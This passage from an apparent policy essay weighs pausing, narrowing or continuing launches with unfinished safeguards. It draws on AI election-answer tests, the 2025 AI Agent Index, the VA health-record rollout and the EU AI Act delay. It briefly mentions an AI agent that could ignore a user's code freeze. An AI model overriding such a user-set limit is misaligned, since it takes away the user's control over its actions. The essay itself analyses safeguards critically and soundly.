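Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published three weeks before the vote, describes the company's work on political bias, misuse and accurate voting information. In an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, the company found that about 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% by Election Day. The share was therefore about ten times as high on the day when voters had the least time to discover and correct a wrong answer.

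Anthropic concluded afterwards that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources and that misuse had remained rare. This does not contradict the test, because a chatbot can link to an official website and still give the wrong deadline. The rate of misuse also does not include wrong answers to voters who ask honest questions, such as where their polling station is.

A similar argument took place two years earlier. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024), the organisers of another test reported that experts had rated half of several AI models' answers to voters' questions as inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. Meta replied that Llama 2 was for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections. The testers pointed out that easily accessible web chatbots were already using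 it. In a version of the article in the Las Vegas Sun, they acknowledged that developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as chatbots.

An AI company can reasonably give developers a less restricted model, since someone building a contract translation tool has little use for advice on polling stations. But a company that builds a public chatbot on that model may assume the model's maker has dealt with election questions, while the maker assumes the company will. A voter who uses the chatbot might then have neither company's protection. The model's maker could prevent this by listing the safeguards that are inactive in its developer interface, so customers know what to add.

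### Undisclosed or absent?

Few makers of AI agents publish much about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published by Leon Staufer and other researchers in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 30 had a system card written specifically for the agent. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of how they behaved as agents.

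The researchers worked mainly from public information, so they counted what companies disclosed, not what the companies had done. If five of the 30 developers published results from internal tests, anywhere from five to 30 could have run such tests. An auditor could narrow this range by getting confidential access to a random sample of the other 25. If six out of ten in the sample had run tests, the best estimate would be 15 of the 25, or 20 of all 30. The auditor would still have to find out whether the tests were any good.

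Many of the agents also run on models from a few large developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An agent with no published tests may benefit from safeguards in the underlying model, but those do not necessarily cover what the agent's maker adds, such as permission to delete a database. Judging by the election test, the version of the model that the agent's maker uses may also lack some of the safeguards its developer has described publicly.

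Companies have good reasons to keep some details private. OpenAI's system card omitted information that attackers could have used, and Anthropic worried about helping competitors. Those reasons apply much more to how a safeguard works than to whether it exists, which products have it and when it was last tested. Microsoft could have told its customers that some log entries were missing, but not how to reproduce the fault.

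A customer who finds no published test results for an agent can ask its maker to share a result in confidence, or to let an independent reviewer confirm that one exists. If the maker agrees, the only problem was disclosure, and the maker can fix that by publishing a summary. If the maker has nothing to show, the customer can still limit what the agent is able to do. Lemkin would probably have done this if he had known that the agent could ignore his code freeze.

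## What happened when launches were paused, narrowed or continued

An organisation that discovers a gap in a safeguard can pause the launch, narrow it or continue. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has done all three with its electronic health record, whose faults had nothing to do with AI. In 2026, the European Union instead let high-risk AI systems stay on the market and postponed the rules they would have had to follow.

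### Two pauses at VA

VA first paused the rollout in 2021, when only the hospital in Spokane was using the new system. GAO had told VA to wait until it had dealt with all serious test findings, and then-Secretary Denis McDonough pledged not to launch elsewhere until VA had addressed the safety risks. VA launched at four more sites in 2022. According to GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2025), none of them had a critical or high-severity test finding at launch.

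Patients were still harmed. Donovan Smith and Butler describe the case of Raymond Sands, a veteran with lung cancer in Ohio, in *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion*. In September 2022, doctors prescribed him antibiotics. VA's system showed a tracking number for another veteran's parcel, so his wife thought the medicine was in the post when it was waiting at a nearby pharmacy. He got it 36 hours late and died eight days afterwards. He was already seriously ill, but VA later classified the delay as "catastrophic". The area's chief pharmacist wrote that staff had reported the tracking fault to Cerner more than once beforehand.

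VA had met GAO's condition at these sites, but that condition covered only faults that testers had found, and staff found this one while using the system. The effect of a pause depends largely on the conditions set for ending it.

VA halted the rollout again in April 2023. By then the first five sites had suffered 360 outages, severe slowdowns and other major malfunctions, according to Nextgov's *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge* (2026). This time VA had a more useful list, because its own team had identified 14 software changes needed for patient safety before any more launches.

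By June 2024, VA had made more than 1,500 changes to the system's configuration, and by July it had closed nine of the 14 safety items. When it announced in December that it would restart, it had not fully resolved three of them, although the restart was 16 months away. About 1,800 other change requests were open in February 2025.

Financial penalties may have helped. In September 2023, VA began charging Oracle if it resolved too few support requests on time, and GAO found that Oracle met those targets from then on. There was no charge for exceeding a separate limit on how long any single request could take, and Oracle kept missing that one. The penalties were probably not the only reason for the improvement, since the worst problems in GAO's figures came before July.

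Staff at the five sites became less unhappy with the system. In 2022, 78% of those who answered VA's survey disagreed that it enabled them to deliver high-quality care. By September 2024 this had fallen to 47%, but 75% still disagreed that the system made them as efficient as possible. Of the 71 users GAO interviewed during the pause, 21 said their experience had improved since April 2023, 34 saw no change and 11 said it had got worse.

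VA made one exception to the pause. In March 2024, it launched the record system at a North Chicago hospital that it runs jointly with the military, and it considered the launch a success. Three administrators who watched the launch told Donovan Smith and Butler that VA had needed extra staff to make the pharmacy work. By August 2025, VA had logged 48 safety events at the hospital in which the record system played a role, one of them major. The launch also slowed repairs elsewhere, because VA moved people to it who would otherwise have worked on a list of about 200 changes.

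### The restart in Michigan

The repairs did not satisfy GAO. Its IT director, Harris, testified at a House hearing in December 2025 that VA had fully implemented only two of GAO's 18 recommendations (*VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, 2025). VA had not implemented a recommendation to get an independent assessment of how well the system worked for staff in real hospitals. Harris warned that without this assessment VA was more likely to launch too early and put patients at risk. Members of Congress worried in a letter published by Senator Murray's office (2025) that VA was speeding up before it had dealt with known defects.

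VA launched the system at four Michigan medical centres on April 11, 2026. *The RoundUP*, VA's staff bulletin, called it the department's largest simultaneous launch, with more than 10,000 new users and 200,000 veterans. VA then launched at nine more sites, making 13 in six months. The first six sites had taken about three and a half years. VA plans to launch at another 26 in 2027.

VA's secretary, Doug Collins, told Congress that the Michigan launch had gone "flawlessly", according to Nextgov's *EHR restart was ‘phenomenal’ despite persistent challenges at initial sites* (2026). Gary Peters, a Democratic senator from Michigan, also said the reports were very positive, FedScoop reported. The Veterans of Foreign Wars, a veterans' group, praised the preparation of staff and the outreach to patients (Orto, in *Beyond Go-Live*). This is some evidence that the launch went well, because the group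 had criticised the earlier launches, but it gave no figures on errors or delays.

There is little independent evidence on the 2026 sites. In November 2026, GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* reported that, according to VA officials, the Michigan hospitals were generally meeting their performance targets. The officials were relying on VA's own data, and a survey of users was unfinished. GAO did assess testing itself. It had planned to watch the 2026 launches before closing two recommendations about serious test findings, and Harris (2026), in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, listed both as implemented by August. This suggests that VA was keeping serious test findings under control, though the 2022 launches had also met that standard. By November, VA had fully implemented seven of the 18 recommendations.

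An association of VA physicians and dentists asked VA to pause the rollout again until it had arranged independent safety reviews and fixed the problems at hospitals already using the system (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*). A former Oracle employee alleged that she lost her job for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans (Oliverio, 2026, *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*). Neither complaint includes a rate of harm at the new sites.

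The most detailed complaints come from staff at the six earlier sites. An internal VA study from 2024 found that primary care visits there had fallen by 30 to 40% and not recovered. A VA spokesman replied that by September 2025 five of the six were more productive than in 2019. Both may be right, because VA's productivity formula includes expenses as well as work, and the study was done a year earlier.

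The spokesman's answer on patient harm is harder to accept. VA's patient safety centre had recorded 4,601 cases of harm in which the system played a role. He said that more than 99% of the cases VA had disclosed involved no actual harm, because managers had told staff to flag every possible problem. If that were true of all 4,601 cases, at most 46 involved harm. But the centre had classified 56 cases as major or catastrophic, so some of those classifications would also have to be wrong.

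### Did the pause make the difference?

The Michigan launch seems to have gone better than the one in Spokane, but too much changed between them to credit the pause alone. Collins blamed the early failures partly on letting each hospital work in its own way, and VA has since standardised its procedures. It also planned to hire 400 people to support the 2026 launches. The hospitals were also different. Leaders at Battle Creek felt prepared because they had already gone through the preparations before the 2023 halt, according to VA OIG's *Inspection of the VA Battle Creek Healthcare System in Michigan* (2026). That may have given Michigan an unusual advantage, which hospitals joining in 2027 may not share.

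The comparison is also skewed because staff in Spokane have had six years to discover harm, while those in Michigan have had less than eight months. Some of the faults at the early sites took years to find. The staff surveys leave out people who have quit. Two doctors told Donovan Smith and Butler that they had resigned largely because of the stress of using the system. If many others did the same, reported satisfaction would rise even if the software didn't change.

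VA could get better evidence by comparing hospitals that have just gone live with similar ones still waiting. If visits fell by 8% in the first group and 3% in the second over the same months, the system would probably account for about five percentage points of the drop. VA could strengthen the comparison by randomly choosing the order in which equally ready sites go live, much as Jharkhand did with its ration shops.

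The cost of the pause is also hard to isolate. The ceiling on Oracle's contract has risen from $10 billion to $27 billion, and the company's co-chief executive, Mike Sicilia, gives the two-year pause as one reason in *‘I’m not here to declare victory’* (Will, 2026). He also says that the system must now serve 195,000 simultaneous users instead of 85,000. An independent estimate in 2022, before the pause, put the cost of the whole rollout at $32.7 billion, and VA now puts it at $37.2 billion. The cost has therefore grown by roughly $4.5 billion, and the pause accounts for only part of that increase.

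The record gives a fairly good reason not to resume a launch with known faults. When VA resumed in 2022, a fault that staff had already reported delayed a patient's treatment. Nobody knows how many patients VA would have harmed by continuing in 2023.

### Europe postpones the rules but not the systems

The EU's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives benefits. Makers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and from August 2, 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline. It postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028, as the National Law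 Review reported that month.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC were late with the technical standards that turn the AI Act's general duties into specific requirements. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard can specify how to measure it. Under the Act, a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The European Commission had also missed its own deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk, and many member states had been late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

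These delays made each other worse. A company that makes a biometric system, such as face recognition, can generally assess its own product only if it follows official standards. Without those standards, it must use an outside assessor approved by a national authority. Starting on time would therefore have sent more companies to assessors when some countries were not ready to approve any.

VA's pause kept the record system out of other hospitals, whereas the Omnibus doesn't keep any product off the market. A company can sell a high-risk recruitment tool throughout most of 2027 without meeting the Act's duties on logs and human oversight, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. By contrast, the US rule of April 2026 required agencies to bring a system into compliance or stop using it.

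In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Companies had practical reasons to want more time, since a firm that guesses what a standard will require may have to rebuild its product when the standard appears, and a small company may be unable to afford that. Supporters of the delay could also argue that duties without standards, assessors or regulators would themselves have been an unfinished safeguard. A bank might have bought a credit-scoring tool assuming the law ensured it was safe, when nobody could yet check.

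Opponents answered that most of the duties do not depend on the standards, which are only one way to show compliance. A company can keep logs or train a reviewer without the standards. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion asking lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. A delay also penalises companies that prepared on time. It exempts more products too, because systems already on the market when the duties begin mostly do not have to comply unless their makers change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2030.

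Opponents of the delay have the stronger argument on logs, because nobody can later recreate records that a system never made, while supporters have the stronger argument on outside assessment, which cannot happen without assessors. Lawmakers could have postponed the assessment requirement and kept the logging requirement on schedule. The Commission had originally proposed that the rules start once standards and other support were available, with the new dates as the latest possible start. The final law has fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but could come before the standards are ready.

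### Four ways to respond to a gap

An agency that cannot finish a safeguard in time has at least four reasonable options.

| Response | When it suits |
|---|---|
| Wait | Errors are severe or hard to reverse, the old system still works, and somebody has the money and authority to finish the safeguard |
| Launch at a scale the fallback can carry | The agency can limit who enters the system, and knows how many cases the fallback can handle |
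| Launch with a manual substitute | Trained people can do the missing job at the expected volume, and somebody checks that they are doing it |
| Launch and disclose the gap | The people affected can use the information, because they have another route or can put off a decision |

Pausing a launch helps only if the agency uses the time to work on the safeguards. An agency that stops a launch and disbands the team will have the same unfinished safeguards a year later and less money to finish them. During a pause, an agency needs a list of what must change, like VA's 14 safety items, and someone outside the project to confirm that the changes work.

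An agency can work out a safe scale from the number of cases its fallback can handle. The invented benefits office can make 300 video calls a month, and its software rejects one applicant in ten, so it can take 3,000 applications a month through the software and send the other 7,000 to the counter. It should start a little below 3,000, because some months will bring more rejections than average.

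Staff often improvise a manual substitute at first. One nurse in Spokane told Donovan Smith and Butler that she kept her own spreadsheet of patients' appointments because reminders vanished from the record system. The spreadsheet may protect her patients, but not the patients of colleagues who don't keep one, and it could fail when she goes on holiday. An agency that plans the substitute can assign staff to it and count the cases. Extra pharmacy staff helped in North Chicago, but VA would need many such teams to do the same at 26 sites in a year.

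Disclosure is the cheapest response, which makes it tempting to use even where people have no other route.

### Failing open and failing closed

An agency has to decide what its system should do when a check is unavailable, whichever option it chooses. A system fails closed if it stops until the check works again, and fails open if it carries on without the check. For example, a bank vault should stay locked in a power cut, but the electric lock on a fire exit should release.

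Failing open and failing closed put the costs on different people. Suppose an identity check is down for a day and 1,000 people each apply for a payment of $5,000. Twenty are impostors, and each genuine applicant who has to wait loses $150 in late fees on rent. If the agency fails open and pays everyone without the check, the government loses $100,000 (20 × $5,000). If the agency fails closed and makes everyone wait, the genuine applicants lose $147,000 (980 × $150). Failing open is cheaper overall, but an agency that looks only at its own budget will fail closed. Failing closed becomes cheaper overall once impostors exceed about 2.9% of applicants, and fraudsters who hear about the outage could push the share past that level.

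Partial measures can cost less than either a full launch or a full pause. If the agency paid everyone $500 at once and the rest after the check, and $500 was enough to cover the rent, the impostors would get $10,000 and no genuine applicant would pay a late fee. HealthCare.gov took a similar approach by offering 90 days of provisional insurance, although the agency running the site then lacked the means to finish many of the checks.

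When a safeguard fails, hospitals often have to fail open, which means carrying on without it, because they cannot stop prescribing. Staff then have to check doses another way, which is safe only if they learn quickly that the safeguard has failed. In September 2025, VA told doctors and pharmacists to stop using a tool that checks medication doses, because they could not tell which of its information was correct. Someone had first reported the fault eight weeks earlier, according to an email that Donovan Smith and Butler obtained. Until the warning, a doctor could have trusted the tool without knowing that anything was wrong. VA's spokesman said that this and other incidents had no effect on patient care.

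### The case for launching early

Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If a new alert would prevent one serious drug injury a week, starting it six months late allows about 26 injuries. While VA paused, more than 160 of its 170 medical centres stayed on a record system more than 30 years old that is expensive to maintain and does not exchange records well with the military or outside doctors. Someone with no health insurance or no income may be much better off with a flawed service now than with a perfect one next year.

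Some faults also appear only in use. The four sites of 2022 had no serious test findings at launch, but staff in Ohio reported problems from the start. Horizon became more reliable partly because Fujitsu fixed bugs found in live branches. OpenAI's model for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. An agency that waits for a system with no known faults may therefore still not know about the faults that use would reveal.

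This argument supports launching early at some sites more strongly than launching quickly everywhere. VA's launches in Michigan, Ohio and Indiana came roughly two months apart. The fault in the dosage tool took eight weeks to go from first report to official warning. With launches so close together, a similar fault could reach the next group of hospitals before anyone there hears of it. Steven Braverman, who was chief operating officer of VA's health service until September 2025, said he had warned the programme's leaders that going too fast would make it harder to find and fix problems at one hospital before launching at the next.

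VA replies that launching at several sites together lets them share what they learn. Neil Evans, who runs the programme, told the December 2025 hearing that it was also more efficient, Healthcare Dive reported. Harris thought it risky to deal with problems at several sites at once. Whether the benefits outweigh the risk depends on whether VA has enough people to investigate problems at four hospitals at the same time.

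Early launches are also unfair to their first users. Patients in Spokane bore the risk while VA learned lessons that may have helped patients in Detroit. An agency that relies on its first users to find faults should fix their systems first, but in May 2026 Senator Patty Murray was still asking VA for a detailed plan to fix the original sites.

### When is waiting worth it?

The invented benefits office can estimate this. Its new software would handle 10,000 applications a month and pay people sooner. Faster payment is worth $40 to each applicant, or $400,000 a month. With too few interviewers, 500 genuine applicants a month never get a call and lose $600 each, or $300,000 a month. Once the office has enough interviewers, that monthly loss falls to $30,000. If the office waits, hiring and training them will take six months.

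If the work takes six months either way, the office should launch now, because it would gain $100,000 a month that it wouldn't get by waiting.

But managers at a live service also have to spend time on the queue when they should be hiring. Suppose the work then takes 12 months. Launching now produces $100,000 a month over that year, or $1.2 million. Waiting produces nothing for six months and then $370,000 a month, or $2.22 million. Waiting is better if being live would stretch the work beyond about eight months. VA risked that sort of slowdown when it moved people from repairs to the launch in North Chicago.

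Starting with fewer applications may work better than either option. If the office sends only 3,000 applications a month through the software, its 300 calls are enough to reach everyone who is rejected. The monthly benefit is $120,000 and the remaining loss is about $9,000, for a net gain of about $111,000. That is slightly more than the office would gain by sending all 10,000 through the software. The short queue also gives managers a better chance of finishing the hiring in six months.

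The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. In the full launch, thousands of people each gain $40 while 500 each lose $600, and some of those 500 could lose their homes. An office that gives extra weight to large losses would wait or start small, even where a full launch has a slightly better total.
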